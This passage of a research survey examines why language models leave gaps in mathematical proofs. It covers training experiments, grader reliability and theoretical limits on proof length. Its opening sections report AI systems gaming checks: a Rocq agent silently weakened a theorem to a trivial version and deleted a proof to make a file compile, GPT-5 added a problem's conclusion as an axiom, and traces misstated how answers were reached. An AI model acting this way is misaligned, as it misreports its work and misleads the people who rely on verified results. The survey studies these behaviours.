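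Paraskevopoulou worried most about the agent silently changing statements to make them easier to prove. The main example concerns programs that never finish. Proofs about such programs often give each run a budget of steps, called fuel. The intended statement was that if the original program runs out of fuel, the translated program also runs out on some budget at least as large.

This is false under the definitions in use, because translation can save steps. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original program and two in the translated one. With a budget of 2, the original runs out, but the translated program finishes with any budget of 2 or more.

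The agent removed the condition that the second budget be at least as large as the first, then set the second budget to zero. Any program runs out of fuel immediately on a budget of zero, so the new statement was true but almost trivial, and Rocq accepted the proof. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem.

The agent sometimes disclosed this problem. It left a comment beside the blocked step explaining why the usual method failed, and produced a correct counterexample. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

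Rocq lets users mark a step as admitted, which leaves it temporarily unproved, like "sorry" in Lean. Paraskevopoulou found that the agent sometimes worked on easier cases while avoiding difficult admitted steps. Doing the easy cases first can be sensible, and some prompts told the agent to leave certain lemmas until last. But a hard step left unproved can hide a false claim. The last two admitted steps in the body of the main proof relied on a false assumption that certain variables could never coincide. The agent fixed the proof.

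On another occasion, the agent got a file to compile by deleting a proof, and Paraskevopoulou had to tell it to put the proof back. The report gives no count of such incidents, and it covers only one project, by someone using the tool for the first time.

### Testing for changed statements

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models often alter a problem to get a proof accepted. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a possible conclusion. The models had to write the premises in Lean as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then try to prove or refute the conclusion. Lean checks the proof but cannot check whether the axioms match the English premises.

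When the models wrote the axioms and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt specified which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Of 124 accepted proofs with a wrong answer, 95 used a faithful translation of the problem.

The result changed when the models worked in two stages, where they first wrote the axioms and the goal and then had to prove the goal without changing either. In the second stage, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%), while DeepSeek-R1 did so once. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed.

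One problem shows how the two models differed. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "Uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, and answered "True". It noted in its trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Comparing the two stages revealed GPT-5's added axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

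Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful translation as gaming, regardless of intent, if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. By that standard, the weakened compiler statement would also be gaming.

When models translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, the resulting statements often fail to capture the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates that only about 43% of 314 proved statements did so. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The estimate is rough because it relies on 45 examples checked by one person.

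### Concealment, error or imitation

A model might take a shortcut because it is hiding a gap it recognizes, has made an ordinary mistake, or is imitating how mathematicians write.

The best evidence for concealment is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized most of its illogical steps when asked about them, and that DeepSeek-R1 noted the trivial reading of the medals problem before using it. But recognizing an error on review is a different task from noticing it while writing. In many traces, the model also discloses its shortcuts, which does not look like an attempt to deceive. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model recalled the shape of a hanging elastic rope, writing "I've seen this", and another wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed".

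Ordinary error more naturally explains the weaker models' illogical steps, which they often failed to recognize, and the compiler agent's false assumption about variables. Shortcuts returned in 17 of 26 new attempts at the same problems, which a persistent inability to do a particular step would explain but random slips would not.

Imitation could explain the wording. Published proofs often report the result of a check without showing it, so a model can learn to write "careful examination" without learning to do the check. Imitation explains the weakened compiler statement less well, since the agent was trying to get Rocq to accept a proof. None of these audits tests imitation directly.

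Arcuschin and colleagues expect shortcuts to persist as long as training rewards only final answers. But such training can still produce mostly sound reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that, in 89.4% of the correct solutions from a model trained this way, earlier statements supported the answer.

### Differences between the trace and the computation

A trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina, and then swapped the names. The model correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 responses, but incorrectly answered no to the second in 126 of 200. It compared the hemispheres correctly in one response to the first question, but in one response to the second it argued that "south of" had no useful meaning for places so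 far apart. Each trace looks coherent on its own, but the order of the names seems to have influenced the answer, and the traces never mention it.

Some researchers remove written steps to test whether they matter. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty delete one sentence at a time and check whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely reduced performance. A proof may still need a step that can be removed without changing the answer, because a reader needs reasons that the model may not have used to find it.

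Even a consistent trace can be an explanation written after the fact, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares solutions that models worked out themselves with solutions they wrote to justify an answer they had been given. Measurements of the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds in all seven models tested, but measurable features of the text did little better than chance in five of them.

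An auditor can therefore find a gap in the written argument without knowing why it is there. Arcuschin and colleagues consider traces more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

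## Training experiments on why models learn to omit steps

Training experiments can help explain why models leave gaps in proofs, because researchers control what a model learns from and can change one thing at a time. A language model first learns to predict text, including proofs written by people. It then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes many answers and learns to produce more of the kinds that earn higher rewards. Four features of this process could teach a model to omit steps: human proofs that leave steps out, rewards based only on the final answer, penalties for length, and graders that miss gaps.

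Of the proposed explanations for why models learn to omit steps, rewarding only the final answer has the strongest experimental support. Experiments also show that models can learn to skip steps from examples, though on much simpler tasks than proofs. The evidence on length penalties and unreliable graders is less direct.

### Learning from solutions with missing steps

Textbook proofs leave out many steps. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, used language models to search proofs from 2,118 mathematics textbooks for implicit or missing steps. The models turned these steps into 918,235 candidate statements with proofs, and the researchers kept 174,431. The final collection has nearly as many of these as it has records taken from the textbooks' own proofs (205,861).

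Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base wrote correct proofs more often when its references included the filled gaps. On 300 textbook exercises, its success rate was 13.25% with no references, 15.54% with related textbook propositions, and 17.38% when filled gaps were added under the same limit on total reference length. Fang and colleagues did not retrain the model for this test, so the results cannot show whether models copy the omissions in textbooks.

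*Mind the Gap* (2025) deleted steps from the worked solutions in the MetaMathQA dataset and trained models on what was left. Accuracy fell by up to 27.83% with the most severe deletions. The paper also trained a model to find and fill in missing steps, then applied that model to existing datasets. Training on the filled-in version of one of them, NuminaMath, raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks from 43.87% to 49.74%.

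Extra text alone does not explain this kind of gain. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, adding steps where the gap-finding model detected a leap raised average accuracy by 3.39 points, while adding them at random places raised it by only 0.64. Because these experiments measured correct answers, they show that incomplete solutions are worse training material, but not that a model trained on them leaves more gaps in its own work.

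### Teaching models to skip steps

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, measured skipping itself. They used three tasks with mechanical steps: solving equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and following a list of turns to find which way someone ends up facing. In ordinary notation, one of the equations is

A·B·x·C − D/F = 0.

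A full solution takes four steps, moving D/F to the other side and then dividing by C, A and B one at a time. A two-step solution does all three divisions at once. It is still complete, since a reader can easily check the combined step.

Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and phi-3-mini, on full solutions, with the number of steps stated in each prompt. They then asked the models for solutions one or two steps shorter and kept those with the requested length and a correct answer. They added these to the full solutions, trained again, and repeated the process for five rounds. They also trained models on the mixed data with no step counts in the prompts, to see whether the models would skip steps without being told to.

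Models trained only on full solutions to addition and direction problems almost never shortened their work when asked. The researchers then added solutions they had shortened themselves by merging or removing steps. After training on these, Llama 2 used exactly one step fewer, as requested, on every addition problem and 86% of the direction problems. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to skip steps by imitating solutions that skip them.

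The table shows how Llama 2 did without step counts in the prompt. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the average number of steps in brackets. The unfamiliar problems had more variables, more digits or more turns than any in training.

| Task | Test problems | Trained on full solutions only | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Familiar | 99.9% (3.19) | 99.8% (2.43) |
| Equations | Unfamiliar | 85.9% (4.79) | 90.7% (4.05) |
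| Equations | Unfamiliar, hardest | 7.9% (11.57) | 8.1% (10.92) |
| Addition | Familiar | 100% (2.86) | 99.2% (1.46) |
| Addition | Unfamiliar | 0.1% (3.25) | 14.0% (1.49) |
| Addition | Unfamiliar, hardest | 0% (3.69) | 4.8% (2.06) |
| Directions | Familiar | 100% (7.01) | 100% (6.45) |
| Directions | Unfamiliar | 90.0% (15.77) | 89.3% (14.87) |
| Directions | Unfamiliar, hardest | 42.0% (19.39) | 51.8% (19.49) |

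Learning to skip steps did little or no harm to accuracy, and improved it on several sets of unfamiliar problems. The training data contained only short solutions with correct answers, and on tasks this mechanical, a correct answer usually means the steps were sound.

Llama 2 also left out steps without being taught to. In the hardest addition problems, both numbers had four to seven digits, so adding them digit by digit takes at least four steps. The model trained only on full solutions wrote an average of 3.69 steps and got every answer wrong. Its training included no incomplete solutions and no reward for brevity. The training problems only used numbers of up to three digits, and the model may have learned the usual length of a solution along with the method. A model trained only on easier proofs could omit steps from a hard one for the same reason. But both models in the study are small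 and old, and the missing step in a proof often requires an idea as well as another round of a known procedure.

### Shortcuts in unwritten reasoning

A model may carry out a step internally without writing it down. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied how reliable such unwritten steps are. They trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early language model, to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing any intermediate results. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so only the remainder on division by 23 counted. A typical problem is

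a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. What is c?

The training problems had one to five steps. When their equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved every new problem of these lengths, 99% of those with six steps, and nearly 90% of those with seven. By changing parts of the model's internal activity and tracing the effects, Lin and colleagues found that it calculated each intermediate result and used it in the next step.

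A model trained on equations in random order did much worse. Even when the test problems listed the equations in order, it solved only 43% of five-step problems and 23% of six-step problems. It seemed to combine the numbers using whatever signs appeared in front of them. That works in the example above, where c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. It fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 must then be subtracted:

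c = 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23.

On five-step problems in order, the model was right 92% of the time when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% of the time when one did, and at most 5% of the time when two or more did. In the training data, each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable. The share of five-step problems with no such step was therefore

(3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32.

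The shortcut gave the right answer to about a third of the longest training problems and to more of the shorter ones, which may be why the model learned it.

Larger models had the same weakness when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys related findings on factual questions, where a model can link the start of a chain directly to its end. In one study it cites, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed such direct links.

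These experiments did not involve proofs, and the models could not write out their work as current models do. But the results give a reason to distrust a step that a model leaves out, since the model may have reached the result through a pattern that often held in its training data but isn't always true.

### Rewarding only the final answer

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of reward types on school-level word problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on each step, but getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitated it. In the paper's best results, 3.4% of solutions with correct answers contained reasoning errors, compared with 14.0% for the previous best. The figures come from different systems,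 so the type of feedback may not account for the whole difference.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring omission in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They examined correct answers to competition problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had been through answer-only training, and looked for unsound reasoning. One of the six patterns they found was the "miracle step", a jump to the correct result with no valid derivation. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation. After two failed guesses, it proposed the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the equation only for n = 1, then declared the pair a solution.

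Mang and colleagues then changed the reward so that a second model scored each whole solution against requirements written for that problem and penalized unsupported jumps. Compared with answer-only training, this reduced miracle steps by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which the model found at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is the best evidence among these experiments that the choice of reward affects how often a model skips a derivation.

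The habit may have started before answer-only training, however. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound reasoning. They suspect that the model had memorized some answers in earlier training and that answer-only reward then reinforced jumping to them. Comparing the same model before and after answer-only training would help test this.

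Most proof problems state their conclusion, so they have no final answer to reward. Any effect of final-answer rewards on proofs must carry over from training on other problems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often judge incorrect proofs to be valid. That fits the explanation, but models could also be bad at proofs because they have had little training on them.

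### Pressure to be brief

A length penalty subtracts a small amount of reward for every token the model writes. The most direct way to test whether it causes skipped steps would be to train the same model with and without the penalty and count the gaps in its proofs, but the available evidence comes from giving models instructions instead.

When Liu and colleagues first asked Llama 2 to solve equations in one step fewer than usual, it always kept to the limit, but only 8.14% of its answers were correct. With two fewer steps, the figure was 2.77%. After further rounds of training on correct short solutions, more than 90% of its short solutions were correct. Asking for fewer steps therefore caused errors until the model had learned which steps it could safely combine.

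Petrov and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. When they asked for shorter proofs, accuracy fell and some solutions lost critical steps. Both results make it plausible that a length penalty would cause gaps, particularly if nothing in training checked whether the shortened argument still worked.

### When leaving a gap pays

A grader that checks the whole proof should discourage gaps, but only if it detects them. Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a blog post about training models on proofs, warns that a grading model might accept a bluff, such as calling a step obvious, which would teach the model being trained to bluff.

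A simple calculation shows when this could happen. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe a real system. Suppose an accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The model has reached a step that it can either fill in or gloss over. Let

- d be the probability that the grader notices the gap;
- q be the probability that the model fills the gap correctly if it tries;
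- ΔL be the number of extra tokens needed to fill it; and
- λ be the length penalty per token.

Assume that the grader accepts a correctly filled step and rejects an incorrect one. Leaving the gap earns 1 − d on average, and trying to fill it earns q − λΔL. Filling therefore pays only if

d > 1 − q + λΔL.

With λ = 0.0001 and ΔL = 2,000, filling in the step adds a length penalty of 0.2. If the model always fills the step correctly (q = 1), filling it earns more reward on average when the grader detects more than 20% of such gaps. If the model succeeds only 60% of the time (q = 0.6), the grader must detect more than 60%. The same grader could therefore train a model to write out easy steps and hide hard ones, which is the pattern that referees of research-level proofs complained about. This pattern can arise without intent, because reinforcement learning favours whichever version earns more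 reward.

Length penalties make step omission worse, but it can occur without them. With no penalty, the threshold for the harder step is still 0.4. Answer-only reward corresponds to d = 0, so a gap does not lower the reward as long as the answer is correct.

The result also depends on how well the grader catches incorrect steps. If it notices an incorrect step only as often as it notices a gap, filling pays when

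d > λΔL/q,

which is about 0.33 for the harder step. Glossing over a step is therefore most attractive when graders find written mistakes easier to spot than missing arguments.

### How often machine graders notice errors

Studies of machine graders give a rough idea of d, although most count all serious errors together instead of reporting gaps separately. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues compared seven models with human experts as graders of university-level proofs. Several models were too generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's average scores were up to 0.18 too high, and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 too high.

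Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. The model therefore failed 9.8% and the experts failed 32.3%. Even if the experts had also failed every proof that the model failed, it would have caught at most

9.8/32.3 ≈ 30%

of the proofs that the experts considered inadequate. In the illustration, a grader like this would make it worthwhile to fill in the easy step but not the hard one. Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient of the four models whose inflated scores the researchers highlight, so most graders should do better.

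*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 48 solutions made by introducing errors, including lemmas applied without justification, into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. Two human annotators agreed to within one point out of seven on 85% of them. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the humans scored 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models tested. The models were therefore less consistent with expert marks than the experts were with each other, but these scores do not measure how often the models detect missing steps.

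A grader can catch every invalid proof by rejecting everything, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how many invalid solutions a grader rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. It compared repeated voting on the whole solution with a two-stage method, in which a model first searches the solution and its parts for possible errors, then checks separately whether each one is real and serious.

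| Grading model | Method | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Two stages | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Two stages, with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini | Voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| gpt-5-mini | Two stages | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

On FirstProof-Eval, which contains research-level problems, detection rates range from about 36% to 62%. In the illustration, those rates are high enough to make filling in an easy step worthwhile but barely reach the threshold for a hard one. Nie and colleagues chose weak graders to imitate problems too hard for the model checking them, so stronger models would probably catch more.

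Graders can also catch more errors if they first restate the proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) had a model rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check them one by one. In one olympiad proof, an earlier lemma had shown that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier lemma but has members of both signs. Stating each module's premises helped expose the error.

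On a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, both this method and ordinary grading found about 90% of the incorrect steps when the results of several runs were combined. The new method raised fewer false alarms, and on errors in research papers it also found more. Combining runs raises the detection rate because a single objection is enough to reject a proof. If one run noticed a gap half the time and the runs were independent, eight runs would all miss it with probability

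0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%.

However, runs of similar models are not independent. In Moshkov and colleagues' practice tests for Nvidia's olympiad system, three versions of the model gave the proof with the invalid symmetry argument full marks in all 24 judgments. More checking would not have helped much if every check was prone to miss the same error.

### Rewarding complete proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 was an early openly described attempt to train a model on the quality of whole proofs. Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 competition problems and a model that tended to write "concise but error-prone" proofs. They asked it to revise its proofs several times to make them more complete, then trained new models in these steps:

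1. **Expert scores.** Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0.
2. **A verifier.** A model learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. If the expert score was s and the prediction was s′, the model earned 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. **A check on the verifier.** The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the reasons for it. Experts therefore rated its criticisms, and another model, the meta-verifier, learned to do the same. Adding these ratings to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without reducing the accuracy of its scores.
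4. **A proof writer.** Another model learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of its own work, and the verifier scored both.
5. **Harder examples.** As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof, had the meta-verifier confirm the reported problems, and used the results to train the next verifier. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

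Correctly formatted answers from the proof writer earned

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score).

The self-assessment scored well if it agreed with the verifier and gave real reasons. This gives the model some incentive to admit a gap that it cannot fill. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap that the verifier notices with probability d, and that the reasons in the self-assessment always get full marks. If the model claims that the proof is complete, it earns 1 when the verifier misses the gap and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1 − d. If it admits the gap, it earns 0.76 when the verifier misses it and 0.24 when the verifier notices, for an average of

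0.76(1 − d) + 0.24d = 0.76 − 0.52d.

Admitting the gap therefore pays when d is greater than 0.5. An unreliable verifier would still reward the false claim.

The training seems to have made the model better at evaluating its own proofs. Shao and colleagues report that when it failed to solve a competition problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. Its proofs also improved when it could revise them up to seven times. On hard problems, the model often identified a proof as invalid but reached the 128,000-token limit before it could fix it, so there can be some pressure to keep proofs short even when the reward has no length penalty. The published scores are for whole proofs, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from filling gaps.

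Moshkov and colleagues adapted this approach to train two specialist versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They made the first by fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote proofs for 15,879 difficult problems and revised unsuccessful ones up to three times, using criticism from a verifier. Most of the 414,890 training examples left after filtering were about judging proofs, with 236,360 assessments of proofs and 52,016 checks on assessments. The rest were 58,543 first attempts at proofs and 67,971 revisions.

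The second version came from reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one to three of four attempts. The model wrote 16 proofs per problem in each training batch. The reward largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2 but left out the self-assessment part, so the model got no extra reward for pointing out a gap in its own proof.

Moshkov and colleagues then had each version write, check and revise proofs for 30 practice problems worth 210 points in total. They also had each version grade 300 proofs, many of them difficult. Each version judged every proof eight times, and a proof was accepted only if all eight judgments gave it full marks. A jury of three other language models provided the reference verdicts.

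| Version | Practice score | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 162 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 165 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 180 | 12.4% | 64.2% |

Both specialists accepted far fewer incorrect proofs but also rejected about two-thirds of the correct ones. The competition system required both to approve a proof, which reduced the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 1.1% and raised the share of correct proofs rejected to 81.3%. Moshkov and colleagues considered this worthwhile during a search, because a rejected proof stays available for revision, while accepting a bad one can end the search. Such a strict grader could be less helpful in training. If it often rejects complete proofs, the model receives less reward for filling a gap correctly, so training does less to encourage it to attempt the hard step.

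## What theory says about how short a proof can be

A different reward might change the habits that models learn in training, but some limits hold however a model is trained. Results about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, give a minimum number of tokens that a model must write to solve certain problems. Results about formal proofs show how much longer a proof can become without lemmas, whoever writes it. The token minimum counts everything the model writes, including its reasoning, so the finished proof can be much shorter. For example, a model can reason for 50,000 tokens and then write a five-line proof.

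### How much a transformer can do per token

A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. If a calculation needs a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model must either fit them into its layers or write down intermediate results and read them back.

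*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what a transformer can compute within its layers. If a transformer writes no intermediate steps and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. Researchers believe that many problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time lie outside TC⁰, but this was still unproved in August 2026, and many of the known limits on transformers depend on it.

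Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power written steps add. For an input of length n, the answer depends on how the number of steps grows:

- **In proportion to log n:** the steps add little. Under standard assumptions, the transformer still cannot always tell whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another.
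- **In proportion to n:** the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Without written steps, some automata are out of reach unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NC¹.
- **As a polynomial in n:** the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

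The positive results use a simulation in which a language model carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. They assume an idealized form of attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions, and a slightly modified normalization step. The limits hold without these two assumptions. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them.

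More steps also add power beyond these three cases. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved under similar assumptions that transformers can solve strictly more problems with about n^1.01 steps than with about n. The same holds when any well-behaved step count r(n) ≥ n is increased to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε > 0. The proof is by contradiction, so it does not identify a familiar problem that needs the extra steps.

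### Minimum lengths for particular problems

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves the minimum number of reasoning steps for specific problems without relying on any unproved conjecture. The simplest is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The obvious method writes the running answer after each bit, which takes N steps. The paper shows that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to N if each of the model's attention heads can look at only one position at a time.

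Suppose the number of steps grew more slowly than N. For long enough strings, one could then fix a small share of the bits so that every head attended only to those. Changing the remaining bits would not affect anything the model wrote. But flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the model's answer would be wrong either before or after the flip.

An attention head that attends to only one position can still take account of all N bits of a string, because the position it attends to can depend on the whole string. For example, a single head can check whether a string consists entirely of 1s by attending to any 0, with no written steps.

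Amiri and colleagues proved similar minimums for finding a median, computing a middle digit of a product, and deciding whether a path exists in a graph. They also showed that if a model could write only filler dots before its answer, the number of dots it needed to compute parity would grow faster than any polynomial in N. The written steps have to carry intermediate results, so a long text can still be inadequate if it leaves too many of them out.

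These minimums depend on the assumed form of attention. Pan and colleagues list parity among the problems that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve, but a single layer can solve it if attention can average over many positions. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, limit how much information can pass from one part of the text to another for each new token. In their model, parity needs no written steps, but deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s needs a number of steps proportional to the string's length, n. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic form of attention would allow much shorter solutions that a model could also learn.

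Because the minimum length grows with the problem, any fixed token budget will be too small for large enough problems, as Tomlinson and colleagues point out. But a model can also write too little when it has room for more. With its internal reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 often refused to count 1s step by step or immediately gave a wrong total.

### Exact shortcuts that fail on longer inputs

Shallow networks can sometimes replace a long series of steps with a much shorter calculation. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one that trained models to skip steps) defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces an automaton exactly on inputs of length T, with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. Such a shortcut need not be a flaw, because it gives the right answer on every input of that length.

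In the direction task from the step-skipping experiments, for example, the automaton has four states, one for each direction. The obvious method updates the direction after every turn. A faster method first combines neighbouring turns in pairs, so that "left, left" becomes "about-face". Eight turns become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight updates. A list of 1,000 turns needs ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

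Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of pairing works for every finite automaton, so a number of layers proportional to log T is always enough. For a large class called solvable automata, the number of layers does not have to grow with T. Turns belong to this class. If a right turn counts as 1, an about-face as 2 and a left turn as 3, the remainder when their sum is divided by 4 gives the final direction. An automaton that tracks every possible shuffle of five objects is not solvable. Assuming logarithmic precision and width polynomial in T, no fixed number of layers can simulate it on inputs of every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

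The counting method also shows how a learned shortcut can be exact in training and fail later. Attention can add, but another part of the network has to turn the total into a remainder. In Liu and colleagues' construction, that part in effect memorizes the answer for each total, so training does not ensure that it is right for unseen totals, such as the larger ones that longer lists produce. The step-by-step method does not have this problem, because its intermediate result is always one of the same four directions.

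For parity, the total is the number of 1s. Only about one in 62,000 random 100-bit strings contains more than 70 of them, so a network trained on such strings gets almost no examples with totals that high. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, small transformers in the best of 20 runs were more than 99% accurate on strings like those in training. They did worse when the share of 1s changed or the strings became longer. Models that learned to write each intermediate state, with attention favouring recent tokens, stayed accurate in both cases.

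### Removing lemmas from a proof

Proof theory studies formal proofs as mathematical objects, including how long they must be. In one standard system, the rule that allows lemmas is called the cut rule. If one argument proves A and another uses A to prove B, the rule combines them into a proof of B. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that, in pure logic, every theorem provable with the cut rule can also be proved without it. Converting a proof that uses cuts into one that doesn't is called cut elimination.

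Cut elimination removes a lemma by working its proof into every place that uses it. According to Carbone, the result is usually a much larger proof with a simpler structure, built from many copies of the same parts. This proof has no gap, unlike one that uses a lemma without proving it.

Suppose a proof has 20 lemmas, each used twice to prove the next, and the last used twice to prove the theorem. For example, let P be a property of whole numbers that holds for 0. Lemma 1 shows that if P holds for x, it holds for x + 1. Applying Lemma 1 twice proves Lemma 2, that if P holds for x, it holds for x + 2. Applying Lemma 2 twice proves Lemma 3, which is the same statement for x + 4, and so on up to Lemma 20, which is the statement for x + 524,288. Applying Lemma 20 twice, starting from 0, proves that P holds for 1,048,576.

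Now remove the lemmas. Lemma 20 becomes two copies of its proof, each containing two uses of Lemma 19. There are then four copies of the proof of Lemma 19, eight of Lemma 18, and finally

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

copies of the argument for Lemma 1. With the lemmas, the proof consists of 21 short arguments.

Some proof formats let a writer refer back to an earlier line instead of copying it. Pudlak notes in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) that losing this option alone can make a proof exponentially longer. But referring back would not help in the example, because each copy of Lemma 1's argument moves to a different number.

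If all we can assume is that P holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next, a proof without lemmas must use all 1,048,576 steps. Suppose a proof left out the step from k to k + 1, for some k below 1,048,576. Its assumptions would all be true of a property that holds for every number up to k and for none after it, but its conclusion, that the property holds for 1,048,576, would be false, so the proof would be invalid.

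### From doubling to towers of exponentials

The growth can be far worse than 2²⁰, because lemmas can be about more complicated properties. Let Q(x) mean "for every y, if P holds for y, then P holds for y + 2ˣ". Q holds for 0, since Q(0) is the basic step. If Q holds for x, it holds for x + 1, because two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹. So Q meets the same two conditions as P, and proving Q(m) proves that P holds for 2ᵐ.

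The same construction applied to Q gives a property R, and proving R(m) proves Q(2ᵐ), which in turn proves that P holds for 2 to the power 2ᵐ. Each new level adds another exponential. Six levels, starting from 0, reach

0 → 1 → 2 → 4 → 16 → 65,536 → 2^65,536.

A proof without lemmas would need at least as many steps as the last number, which has 19,729 digits.

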